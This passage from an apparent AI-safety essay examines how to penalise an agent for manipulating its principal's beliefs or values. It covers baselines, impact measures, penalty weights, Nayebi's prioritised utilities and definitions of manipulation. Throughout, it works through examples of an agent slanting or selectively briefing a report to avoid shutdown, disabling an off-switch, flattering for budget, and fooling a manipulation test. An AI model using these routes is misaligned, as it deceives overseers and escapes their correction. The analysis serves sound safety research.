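Harms had advised against making such formulas central to training and thought it safer to have a model imitate well-chosen examples. But before the flaw was found, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) listed training agents on a formal corrigibility metric among several methods worth testing. As far as Harms could tell, none of the researchers who read the original proposal had noticed the flaw. Withdrawing the formula doesn't settle which baseline to use, since a better definition of power would still need something like sim to protect the principal's values.

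### The principal before and after

A designer could use the principal's actual views, from either before or after the agent acts, instead of imagining what would have happened without the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, tested these and other choices. In their model, a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, determines how the person rates each of the agent's actions, and those actions can change the state.

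One of their examples is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates each showing at −100 before his conversion and at 100 afterwards. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 on the first showing and gains 100 on each later one, so it converts him whenever it has at least three steps. If it scores every showing by Bob's final ratings, it converts him even when there is only one step.

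Judging everything by Bob's initial state protects him only if that state is good. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts work, the system keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. A penalty on distance from the principal's initial beliefs would have the same problem. Suppose a newspaper is about to report an accident on the agent's project. The agent gains by keeping the newspaper from the principal if the baseline is the principal's initial credence, but by letting the principal read it if the baseline is the null policy.

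An agent that serves someone's initial values may also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that judges everything by his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, while he grows increasingly unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues also tried judging each moment by the values the person would have had by then without the system, which is the null-policy baseline again. This version allows for people's natural development, but it does not help them develop further, and it still pushes the poet into poetry. A stricter version forbids any departure from that natural development, much as a sim of 1 would. Under that version, the only optimal policy in most of their examples was to do nothing.

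Their own proposal accepts influence if the result is at least as good as inaction, as judged from every state the person could reach. A lesson that a student would endorse both before and after it could pass this test. But inaction always passes, and it is the only option that can when a person's possible selves disagree as sharply as Bob's do. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a real system following this rule would often recommend inaction. They would look at the whole course of a person's development and ask, among other things, whether the person endorses it at the end. By that criterion alone, Bob's conversion would be acceptable, because the converted Bob is glad of it. They therefore add other requirements, including that the changes have a sound basis in knowledge and that manipulation is limited. These requirements need their own standards for what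 counts as sound or manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues also show why a designer can't choose the baseline by mathematics alone. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe somebody who dreads exercise until they take it up and then loves it. Most people would side with Bob's earlier self but with the exerciser's later self. To justify this, the designer has to say which self judges better, and the model doesn't contain that information.

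### An allowance of influence

A commenter on Harms's proposal suggested that each instruction should have its own approved amount of influence. A principal who asks an agent to teach them philosophy presumably expects to change their mind about some things. The agent would compare ways of carrying out the instruction and choose one with an ordinary amount of influence, without steering the principal towards a conclusion or ensuring that the lesson has no effect. If it expected to have much more or less influence than usual, it would ask.

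In the project report example, suppose the principal asks for a report and allows it to shift their credence by 0.1 without penalty. The honest report now incurs no penalty, but it still scores only 4, compared with 5 for silence. A slightly slanted report that raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.6 also incurs no penalty, and it scores 6. Once λ exceeds 10, the agent prefers this report to a heavily slanted one. It then uses its whole allowance to push the principal's credence in the wrong direction, because the allowance limits only the size of the shift.

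Harms had a similar worry about values. Somebody might offer resources to any agent that brainwashes its principal, and an agent with an influence allowance could use it to take that deal instead of to teach. The commenter replied that both the kind and the amount of influence should be typical of the task. They also thought the agent should perhaps pass such offers on to the principal, who might welcome some of them. A smoker, for example, might gladly let an insurance company pay them to quit.

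The typical change in belief is a reasonable guide for familiar tasks such as lessons, because people know roughly how much a good teacher changes a student's mind. It is less useful when the news is unusual. For example, a warning that should end a project may have to shift the principal's credence much more than earlier reports did.

### What the principal would conclude after reflection

The baselines so far all use a mind that the principal has, had or would have had in some ordinary course of events. Another possibility is an ideal version of that mind. Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that any strong form of corrigibility needs one. In Armstrong's example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide a fortune among several grandnephews and asks a valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet can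 influence the will just by choosing which albums go on top.

A representative selection seems fair, but it has to represent what matters to the billionaire. Suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness but also likes flattery, and would admit it after some coaxing. Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as they would have in their prime, but misremembers what they were like then. The valet must choose between serving the present billionaire, the past one and the one the billionaire remembers. If the billionaire asks for advice on which charities are good, the valet has even more room to shape what the billionaire ends up valuing.

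Banning particular methods of persuasion doesn't help if an agent can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concludes that designers have to compare what the person ends up believing and valuing with an idealised version of that outcome. But an agent that could work out the ideal outcome could aim for it directly, and corrigibility would add little.

Paul Christiano, whose idea of corrigibility the post was criticising, replied in the comments that the designers could ask what the agent is trying to achieve instead of judging the outcome. If the agent admits that it is trying to make someone believe something, the person can object and the agent can change course. If it hides its aim, consistent questioning should force it into more and more elaborate lies, which would make the failure easier to recognise. Armstrong doubted this, because an agent can easily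 mislead someone with truthful answers.

Dai's objection in the same discussion applies even if the AI has no bad intentions. An AI might offer to present the best arguments for and against some moral view and answer every question honestly, but give some kinds of argument too much weight because its grasp of moral philosophy is flawed. Its skill at explaining those arguments also makes them convincing, so the person may adopt a mistaken view without either of them noticing. If the AI is supposed to serve the person as they were before the conversation, it should undo the change, but it doesn't recognize the mistake. If it is supposed to serve the person as they are now, it has just changed the standard by which it will judge its later work.

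Christiano chose the current person as the point of comparison, and wanted the AI to influence people's values only in the way that they want, so that they end up no worse off than with normal reflection. Dai pointed out that people often have little idea how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the change, and that small errors could build up into large ones. Christiano agreed that this was an open problem but considered it separate and less urgent. Christiano also suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties may have done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they never endorsed.

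"Normal reflection" already includes many accidents, so it is a modest standard. A more demanding standard would be what the principal would conclude after considering every relevant argument for as long as they liked. Nobody can observe that conclusion, so a designer would have to predict it, probably with the help of an AI. Any bias in how the AI judges the quality of arguments would affect both the baseline and the advice. The conclusion might also depend on the order in which the principal met the arguments, in which case there would be no single conclusion to predict.

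### What the evidence supports

A baseline is easier to choose for beliefs than for values, because evidence can make some beliefs more reasonable than others. In the project report example, the agent's evidence supports a credence of 0.4 that the project is safe. Suppose the designers use that as the baseline instead of 0.5, the credence the principal would have if the agent said nothing. The table includes a report that selects true facts and leaves out the bad news.

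| Action | Credence | Distance from 0.4 | Score | λ = 5 | λ = 15 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 − 0.1λ | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Honest report | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Selected true facts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 − 0.3λ | 5.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Slanted report | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 − 0.4λ | 6 | 2 | −2 |

All four actions score 4 at λ = 10, and above that weight the honest report scores highest. No weight could make it do so with silence as the baseline. The agent now has a reason to lower the principal's credence to 0.4 and no reason to lower it further. It also reports good news honestly. If the evidence supported 0.7, an honest report would score 7, silence 5 − 0.2λ, and the slanted report 8 − 0.1λ, so the honest report would again score highest above λ = 10. The required weight still rises with the stake.

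This baseline is difficult to set because somebody has to know what the evidence supports. If the designers wrongly set it at 0.6, an agent with λ above 10 will raise the principal's credence to 0.6, so the penalty gives it an incentive to mislead the principal. Designers who know that 0.4 is correct can tell the principal themselves and don't need the agent's report. The approach is more useful when designers can find the right answers to some questions and train the agent on those, hoping it will be just as honest about the rest.

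The designers also have to decide whose evidence counts. The principal hasn't heard the bad news, so the principal's own evidence supports 0.5. If that is the baseline, silence incurs no penalty and again scores better than the warning. The baseline therefore has to include what the agent knows. But if the designers learn what the agent knows only by asking it, the agent can claim that its evidence supports 0.8 and avoid any penalty for the slanted report.

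An agent that can't misreport its evidence may still choose which evidence to collect. When Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor slants the investigation, the judge still believes exactly what its result supports. A penalty on the distance between the judge's belief and what the evidence supports would be zero for both the slanted investigation and a complete one, so the prosecutor would choose the slanted one at every λ because it wins more convictions. To prevent this, the designers would have to base the target on the evidence a fair investigation would have found, and somebody would have to carry out that investigation or predict its result.

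For values, there may be no such target even in principle, because no investigation could tell the principal how much risk to accept.

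## Would a limit on side effects protect the principal's beliefs?

To penalise changes in beliefs or values, designers have to single them out, measure them and choose something to compare them with. An *impact measure* avoids much of this by penalising an agent for changing the world in general, for example by breaking a vase. Its designers don't have to define manipulation, but they have to hope that misleading the principal has large enough effects for the penalty to discourage it.

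Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The penalty is the average drop, over all possible states, in how easily the agent could reach each one compared with the baseline. In one of their tests, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box sideways or take a shorter route by pushing it into a corner, where it stays for good. The agent can't exactly undo either push, but pushing the box into the corner rules out many more arrangements of the room. That makes the penalty larger, so the agent takes the longer route.

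*Attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

score = R − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing).

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it pursued only that goal after taking the action or doing nothing. The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the designers want. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the one the designers want. In simple grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals led the agent to avoid side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner.

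The project report shows how this measure might treat persuasion. Suppose each auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the principal lets the agent continue and 0 if not. The value the agent can attain for each goal then equals its chance of continuing, which is 0.5 if it says nothing. The table compares a penalty on all changes in this value with a penalty on losses only, both at λ = 7.5.

| Report | Chance of carrying on | Change in what the agent can attain | Score, all changes penalised | Score, only losses penalised |
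|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | none | 5 | 5 |
| Honest warning | 0.4 | −20% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slanted report | 0.8 | +60% | 3.5 | 8 |

When all changes count, the scores are the same as under a belief-shift penalty with λ = 15, so the honest warning still scores worst. The designers can get these scores without measuring the principal's credence, because here the credence determines what happens to the agent.

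A penalty that covers only losses does not penalise the slanted report, because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue everything else. Turner and colleagues penalise gains too for this reason. In one of their grid worlds, the run ended early unless the agent disabled an off-switch within two steps. The agent left the switch alone when the penalty covered all changes, but disabled it when the penalty covered only losses, as relative reachability normally does. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in their own version of this test. They add that penalising all changes can also hinder desirable ones.

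### When does a changed mind register?

Attainable utility preservation registers a change in the principal's beliefs if the principal acts on it in a way that affects what the agent could do, but it can easily miss the effect if the principal acts later. One version of Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off-switch because it compared its prospects immediately after each action. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it straight away seemed to change very little. With the settings Turner and colleagues used, the penalty before scaling was 1 when it should have been 250. They corrected this by comparing the agent's prospects after several further steps of doing nothing.

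Persuasion creates the same difficulty. Suppose the principal will decide next month whether to continue the project. If the agent could persuade the principal just as well tomorrow, persuading them today hardly changes what the agent can attain. A comparison over a longer period detects the effect of persuasion only if that period extends past the decision.

Comparisons of this kind all miss a change of mind that the agent could easily reverse. Suppose one auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step at which the principal doubts that the project is safe. With Turner and colleagues' settings, an agent that leaves the doubt alone can attain 250 in total. If it sends a slanted report that removes the doubt but could restore it with one more message, it can still attain about 249, so the penalty is tiny. If no message could restore the doubt, it can attain 0, and the penalty is the largest possible.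 A more persuasive agent is therefore penalized less for changing the principal's mind. Relative reachability has the same problem, because a very persuasive agent can still reach every state of the principal's mind.

Even a measure that detected every change in the principal's beliefs would record only the size of the change. Suppose one agent truthfully reports that a project failed its safety tests, and another invents the same result for a project that passed. If both principals end their projects, the two reports have the same impact. Now suppose the tests failed, but the principal plans to continue and asks whether all is well. A false "yes" changes nothing, so it incurs no penalty, while the truth would end the project and incur a large one. If the project later causes an accident, the lie still incurs no penalty, because the accident would also have happened if the agent had said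 nothing.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

An impact measure also needs a value for λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose one. They show that λ is large enough to prevent harmful acts if it is at least

largest possible gain / smallest penalty on a harmful act.

The weight this rule sets on belief shift can be far larger than necessary. In the project report example, the most the agent can gain over silence is 5. If the smallest harmful shift in credence is 0.01, the rule sets the weight at 500, although any weight above 10 would be enough. The weight is so high because the rule divides the largest gain by the smallest harmful shift, even though small shifts in this example bring only small gains.

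If the penalty's weight is too large, the agent becomes useless. Overman and Bayati prove that if every action except doing nothing carries some penalty, the agent always does nothing once the weight exceeds some threshold. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the run and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. With a penalty weight of λ, finishing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

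Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. This works if the agent's first useful behaviour is also harmless. In the project report example, the agent goes straight from silence to the slanted report as the penalty falls. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the penalty's weight, λ, automatically, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones. But this method depends on somebody noticing the harm. If the agent has misled the principal, the principal may report no harm, and λ will fall.

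### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the agent's safety requirements above its task instead of setting a single penalty against it. In a later talk, Nayebi gives the reason that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The design uses a simple game in which an assistant proposes an action and may send the principal a message. The assistant can wait for approval, disable the off-switch and act at once, or shut itself down. If it waits, the principal either approves the action or switches it off. The assistant has five utilities, in order of priority:

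1. Deference is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. Switch access falls below 0 if the assistant changes the chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls below 0 if the assistant changes the expected value of a set of auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation.
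5. Task utility is whatever the work is worth, between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, so the order of priority still rests on finite weights. It holds because the task utility has a limit and the weights are far enough apart. For low impact, with weight α₄, and the task, with weight α₅, Nayebi requires

α₄ / α₅ > 2B / c,

where c is the smallest impact above zero. This has the same form as Overman and Bayati's rule, since 2B is the most that the assistant could gain on its task. If B is 10 and c is 0.1, low impact must weigh more than 200 times as much as the task. If c is 0.001, it must weigh more than 20,000 times as much. The limit on task utility has a cost too, because the assistant has no reason to prefer one achievement to another if both exceed the limit.

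Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an assistant is to wait for approval, leave the switch working, say only true things and choose a message with the least impact. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. This result holds whatever the principal knows and however they respond. If the assistant learns its utilities or plans imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of breaking a safety requirement grows in proportion to the error.

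A further theorem covers many rounds and any copies the assistant makes, provided they inherit its utilities. This guarantee is much weaker because the proof has to allow for the worst possible outcome in later rounds. It therefore holds only if the discount factor γ is low. This factor is how much a reward in the next round counts relative to the same reward now. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the order of the weights lowers it to less than 1/10. This is because the proof needs α₄ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that the ordering makes larger than 4.5α₄. The bound on the chance of failure then grows more than tenfold with each further round. By comparison, Turner and colleagues' agents had a discount factor of 0.996. For assistants that look further ahead, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

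Neither theorem guarantees that the principal will make good decisions. Nayebi also proves that the principal won't lose on average in the single-round game, but the proof assumes vigilance, which Carey and Everitt require an agent to ensure. In Nayebi's counterexample, the principal approves everything, and the assistant causes a loss of 2 while meeting every safety requirement. Switching it off would have caused a loss of only 1.

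### Whose beliefs, and what counts as true?

The beliefs in Nayebi's "belief-based" low-impact utility are the assistant's own. The assistant can't observe the whole state of the world, so it uses its own probabilities to estimate how well each auxiliary goal would fare if it acted and if it did nothing. The principal's beliefs matter only if the designers treat them as part of the state of the world and include an auxiliary goal that depends on them.

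The auxiliary goals that Nayebi suggests in a 2026 version of the paper don't fill this gap. One tracks the highest chance of shutdown that anyone or anything outside the assistant could bring about. Jamming the switch lowers this chance, but talking the principal out of pressing it doesn't, because they could still press it. Another tracks whether the assistant's utilities and their weights stay the same. An honest report would count as having an impact if it led the principal to immediately correct a mistake in those utilities or weights.

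The truthfulness utility does not depend on the principal's beliefs either. The assistant's messages belong to a formal language that describes the state of the world and what the assistant has observed. A sentence is true if its description is correct, regardless of what the assistant believes or the principal concludes. An honest mistake is therefore penalised as much as a lie, which gives the assistant a reason to say only what its evidence guarantees. The assistant also gets the maximum score if it stays silent or reports only the favourable facts.

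Nayebi recognises that a true message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the low-impact utility to block true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. Whether the utility blocks them depends on the auxiliary goals. In the table, the assistant proposes to continue the project and chooses what to tell the principal. The principal's credence is the only auxiliary goal, so the impact is the difference between that credence and 0.5.

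| Message | Credence | Truthfulness | Low impact | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Honest warning | 0.4 | 1 | −0.1 | 4 |
| Selected true facts | 0.7 | 1 | −0.2 | 7 |
| Slanted report | 0.8 | −1 | −0.3 | 8 |

Truthfulness rules out the slanted report, and low impact then makes silence the best choice. If none of the auxiliary goals depended on the credence, the three truthful messages would tie on impact. The assistant would then send the selected facts, because in the last step of Nayebi's proof it picks the remaining message with the highest expected task utility, given how the principal will respond. Such persuasion may benefit the principal if the task utility is right, but if it is wrong, as in the case that worried Soares and colleagues, the assistant has a reason to select facts that hide the mistake.

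### Does strict priority leave the agent anything to say?

With an ordinary penalty, a small shift in belief incurs only a small penalty, so the assistant can still speak if speaking is useful enough. Under strict priority, the usefulness of a message matters only when two messages have exactly the same impact. Almost any informative sentence shifts some credence slightly. If the low-impact utility counts such shifts, the assistant will stay silent even when a sentence would greatly help with its task, and the principal will have to approve or reject its proposals without any explanation.

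Finite weights don't avoid this problem. Nayebi's condition requires the weights to be large enough that the smallest impact outweighs the largest possible gain on the task. This assumes that there is a smallest impact, which is true if the auxiliary goals can take only a limited set of values. But credences can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight would satisfy the condition.

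The 2026 version offers two adjustments for cases where the smallest impact is very small. The first rounds every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, a sentence that shifts a credence by 0.001 counts as a shift of 0.05. This keeps the weights finite but makes silence even more attractive.

The second adjustment ignores impacts below a margin τ, which does let the assistant speak. But the assistant would use the margin to persuade, as it did with the allowance of influence, though now only with true statements. Impacts just above the margin also receive almost no penalty, so designers may need to add rounding to keep a minimum penalty.

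Designers could also add a utility for answering the principal's questions fully and rank it above low impact. The assistant would then give the warning when the principal asked about safety, even though it would shift the principal's credence. But as with a penalty for withholding, the designers would have to define which omissions count.

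## What separates manipulation from honest advice?

A rule about omissions has to distinguish a report that misleads its reader from one that is merely short. That is part of a larger problem. A penalty on belief shift needs no definition of manipulation, but a penalty on manipulation itself does. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many definitions, and they disagree even about ordinary cases such as these:

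- *Warning*: the agent truthfully tells the principal that a project has failed a safety test, and the principal cancels it.
- *Selective briefing*: the agent reports only true facts but leaves out the failed test, and the principal continues the project.
- *Flattery*: the agent praises the principal for past decisions that both of them know were good. The principal comes to believe nothing false, but warms to the agent and gives it a larger budget.
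- *Teaching*: the principal asks to learn about wetlands. After months of patient lessons, the principal cares about wetlands and wants to move the project away from one.

Suppose in each case the agent gains from the result and chose its words to bring it about. Most people would probably still call the warning and the teaching honest. They would call the selective briefing manipulative, and probably the flattery too, though only mildly. The table shows which cases count as manipulation under several definitions.

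| Manipulation is ... | Warning | Selective briefing | Flattery | Teaching | What a penalty would have to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any shift in beliefs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The size of the shift |
| influence chosen for its effect on the person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the agent would speak differently if the effect gained it nothing |
| intentionally causing a false belief | No | Yes | No | No | What the agent intends and believes |
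| hidden influence | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | What the person hasn't noticed |
| influence that works through a mistake | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Which beliefs, feelings and desires are mistaken |
| influence that is careless of reasons | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Whether the agent would say the same if the facts were different |
| influence that worsens understanding | No | Yes | No | No | How well the person understands the situation |

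A penalty on belief shift classifies only the selective briefing correctly. Every other definition also counts it as manipulation, so the definitions differ only on the remaining cases.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four features that could be used to define manipulation, but doesn't settle on a definition. The first is an incentive, which a system has if influencing people raises its reward in training. Designers can look for incentives by studying the training set-up, without watching what the system does. But an incentive isn't necessary for manipulation, since a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels in its training data. It isn't sufficient either, because a system may never learn to exploit it. A penalty on incentives would also rule out useful software, such as a program that chooses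 maths exercises to improve students' knowledge.

Intent, the second feature, means that the system plans how its behaviour will affect some objective. This requirement rules out accidents, such as when a system happens on a manipulative action while trying things at random. To detect intent, designers would need to know what the agent expects its words to do, and a language model's expectations are hard to read from its internal workings. They could instead change how a person responds to the agent and see whether the agent adapts to keep its influence. But in all four cases the agent has both an incentive and an intention, so neither feature distinguishes the warning from the flattery.

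Covertness separates them better. On this account, a system persuades people who know it is influencing them and accept it, coerces those who know and don't accept it, and may be manipulating those who don't know. The selective briefing is covert, unlike the warning. Flattery is covert only if the principal doesn't see its purpose. The teaching is harder to classify because the principal knows about the lessons but may not notice that they change what the principal wants, or know that the agent hoped they would.

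A penalty for covertness would need a rule about what the principal has to know. People may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Asking them is also unreliable, since the question "did the system change your behaviour?" can prompt people to say yes.

The last feature is harm. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. The selective briefing then counts as manipulation if the project causes an accident, but not if the project avoids one by luck. Whether the teaching is harmful depends on whether the standard is the principal's old wishes or their new ones. Designers face the same choice when they pick a baseline.

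### Intending a false belief

Definitions of deception are more settled. Most require that the deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This covers true but misleading statements as well as lies.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a causal test of intention from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so it wouldn't mind switching if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The paper's example is a game in which one player, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The first player does best by always defending, because the second attacks only after a retreat. If the second player were certain not to attack, the first would retreat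 when weak, so defending when weak is a bluff intended to prevent an attack.

The same test applies to the project report. The slanted version is worth 8 to the agent because it raises the principal's credence to 0.8. If the credence were going to be 0.8 whatever the agent said, every report would be worth 8, and the agent would be willing to send the honest one. The agent therefore intends the principal to have that credence. By contrast, the indifferent agent that slants its report to attract customers would be willing to send the honest report if the customers were guaranteed. It doesn't intend to mislead the principal, so a penalty for intentional deception would not apply.

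Because the test refers only to behaviour, designers don't have to find an intention inside the agent. They still need evidence of what the agent believes and how it would behave if the principal's belief were already fixed. An agent that recognised the experiment could behave differently. Even if the test works well, a penalty for deception doesn't apply to flattery that leaves the principal's beliefs accurate.

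### Bypassing reason, hiding and making mistakes

Philosophers usually want a definition of manipulation that includes flattery, guilt trips and nagging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one popular idea, that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Read literally, this definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they work as people imagine, but none of the four cases, because even the flattered principal can still think about the budget. If bypassing reason means any influence that isn't rational, the definition covers the flattery but also dressing well for an interview.

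*Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes manipulation as trickery that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug will halve their yearly risk of a stroke, knowing that the risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The statement is true, but Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative if the doctor chose that wording to alarm the patient. A penalty could detect this only by comparing the message with other ways of stating the same fact.

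Sunstein doesn't think any single definition covers every case. A definition that requires trickery, for example, leaves out guilt trips that don't involve it. Replacing "trickery" with "influence" makes the definition too broad, because it then includes condescension, which also fails to respect people's capacity to choose. Sunstein earlier wrote, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), that manipulation does not "sufficiently" engage this capacity, which leaves a penalty's designers to decide how much engagement is enough.

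Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to their targets. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator must hide the intention rather than the influence, but a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither.

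Robert Noggle argues that manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by getting someone to make a mistake. A trick gives someone a false belief or an inappropriate feeling, or draws their attention to the wrong thing. Pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. On this account, the flattery is manipulative if the principal lets a warm feeling influence the budget more than it should. The teaching is manipulative only if it is a mistake to care so much about wetlands.

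Philosophers who hold views of this kind disagree about whether the influencer's own judgment or an objective standard determines what counts as a mistake. If the influencer's judgment does, an agent that sincerely teaches something false is not manipulating anyone. If the standard is objective, the designers of a penalty need a correct account of what people should believe, feel and want. Sunstein adds that manipulation can prevent mistakes, as when somebody manipulates a friend into not smoking.

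Michael Klenk's account focuses instead on the influencer's carelessness. On this view, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people real reasons to do what the manipulators want. The account suits software that has nothing like a human intention, such as a program that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. An agent that gives truth no value of its own warns the principal only because a warning works, and would have invented the failed test if that had worked better. Its warning would therefore count as manipulation, even though everything in it is true and the principal is right to cancel the project.

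At least in simple cases, the designers could test for carelessness by showing the agent an otherwise identical project that passed its safety test and seeing whether it gives the same warning. This requires realistic copies of the situation, with facts that the designers know and the principal doesn't. The test also evaluates the agent more than the message, so a penalty based on it would apply to an honest warning from a careless agent and discourage the agent from giving it.

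Any definition based on the victim's state of mind leaves out manipulation that forces the victim's hand without misleading them. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him, because hospital rules require it when an officer asks. An agent could similarly sign contracts that make its project too expensive to cancel, so that the principal would have to continue despite understanding the situation.

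Shlomo Cohen concludes that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation. In Cohen's view, a case is more manipulative the more typical features it has, such as exploiting a weakness or hiding the influence, and there is no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill likewise suggests asking about such features directly, without first agreeing on a definition. A penalty could add up points for each feature, much as the courtroom experiment did with its eleven strategies. The designers would then have to decide how many points each feature gets.

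### Influence chosen for its effect

Christiano has proposed a criterion based on whether the AI is optimising its behaviour to have some effect on the person, regardless of what the principal believes or the quality of the agent's reasons. He was answering the worry that an AI might manipulate people while sincerely thinking that it was helping them and being completely open about it. Christiano replied that what the AI thinks it is doing doesn't matter, and that selecting behaviour for its effect on a person is close to the central case that corrigibility is meant to exclude.

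All four of the original cases fail this test because the agent chose its words for their effect. But an agent would pass if it reported the failed safety test because the principal had asked, without considering what the principal would do next. It would also pass if it left out the safety test to save space. Byrnes's objection that good teaching requires choosing words for their effect applies in full.

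One critic argued that an AI can't avoid optimising for effects on people, just as someone keeping an infant alive in the wilderness can't avoid shaping it in countless other ways. Christiano replied that an instruction to choose whatever gives the child the best chance of survival is quite definite, and that any other effects are by-products the AI isn't optimising for. This answers the objection, but a criterion that rules out only optimised effects still permits false beliefs that arise as by-products, just as indifference does.

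Another critic imagined a user who asks an AI for help staying alive. The AI converts the user to a religion because a church will provide a support group. The conversion is only a means to the user's goal, but the user might well object to it. The critic thought that the AI would need a further rule against manipulation, and that its overseers would have to decide whether religious education counts as manipulation.

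A third participant suggested that the difference depends on what the user asked for. An AI is incorrigible if it disconnects its shutdown button because it was asked to keep someone safe, but not if it was asked to disconnect the button. By the same reasoning, the principal who asks about wetlands has agreed to learn about them, but not to be given information chosen to get the project moved. The participant wasn't sure how far reasoning about a shutdown button applies to influencing someone's beliefs.

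To penalise manipulation, designers would have to detect it. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong suggests a sign of it. If an AI is honestly learning what someone wants, the answer it reaches shouldn't depend much on its own starting preferences. Suppose an AI scores 10 if a principal wants speed and gets it, and 6 if the principal wants caution and gets it. A manipulative AI makes the principal want speed. If the designers double the score for caution to 12, it makes the principal want caution instead. An AI that only finds out what the principal wants would get the same answer under both scoring rules.

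Armstrong also found a way around this test. A manipulative AI could make the principal agree to whatever it suggests. Since this would be useful to an AI with almost any preferences, changing the scores would not change what the AI does to the principal, and the manipulation would look like honest learning.

### Can better understanding mark an explanation?

An honest explainer and a manipulator do many of the same things, as Armstrong points out in *How much can value learning be disentangled*. Both simplify, leave out details and emphasise some facts over others. Even the whole truth can mislead someone if a clever speaker chooses the order of the facts. The only difference Armstrong can find is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But if designers reward an AI for improving the listener's understanding, they give it a set of mental states to produce in the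 listener, which is what they were trying to avoid.

A commenter doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so calling the result "understanding" relies partly on values. This reply seems more convincing for teaching than for the selective briefing, where the principal needs to know whether the project failed its test, whatever their values.

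Learning something true can leave a person worse off. Another commenter gives an example with two gambling machines. Suppose a player thinks that machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. The player is too optimistic about both but correctly chooses B. If someone then shows the player a long run of genuine results from B, the player learns that B pays only 2/3 and switches to A, which they still think pays 1 but really pays 1/2.

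The total error in the player's two estimates has fallen from 11/6 to 1/2, so a penalty based on the distance between beliefs and the truth would count this as help. If the informant did it on purpose, the commenter would call it manipulation. To catch it, the penalty would have to depend on whether the player now makes better decisions, which requires knowing what the player wants.

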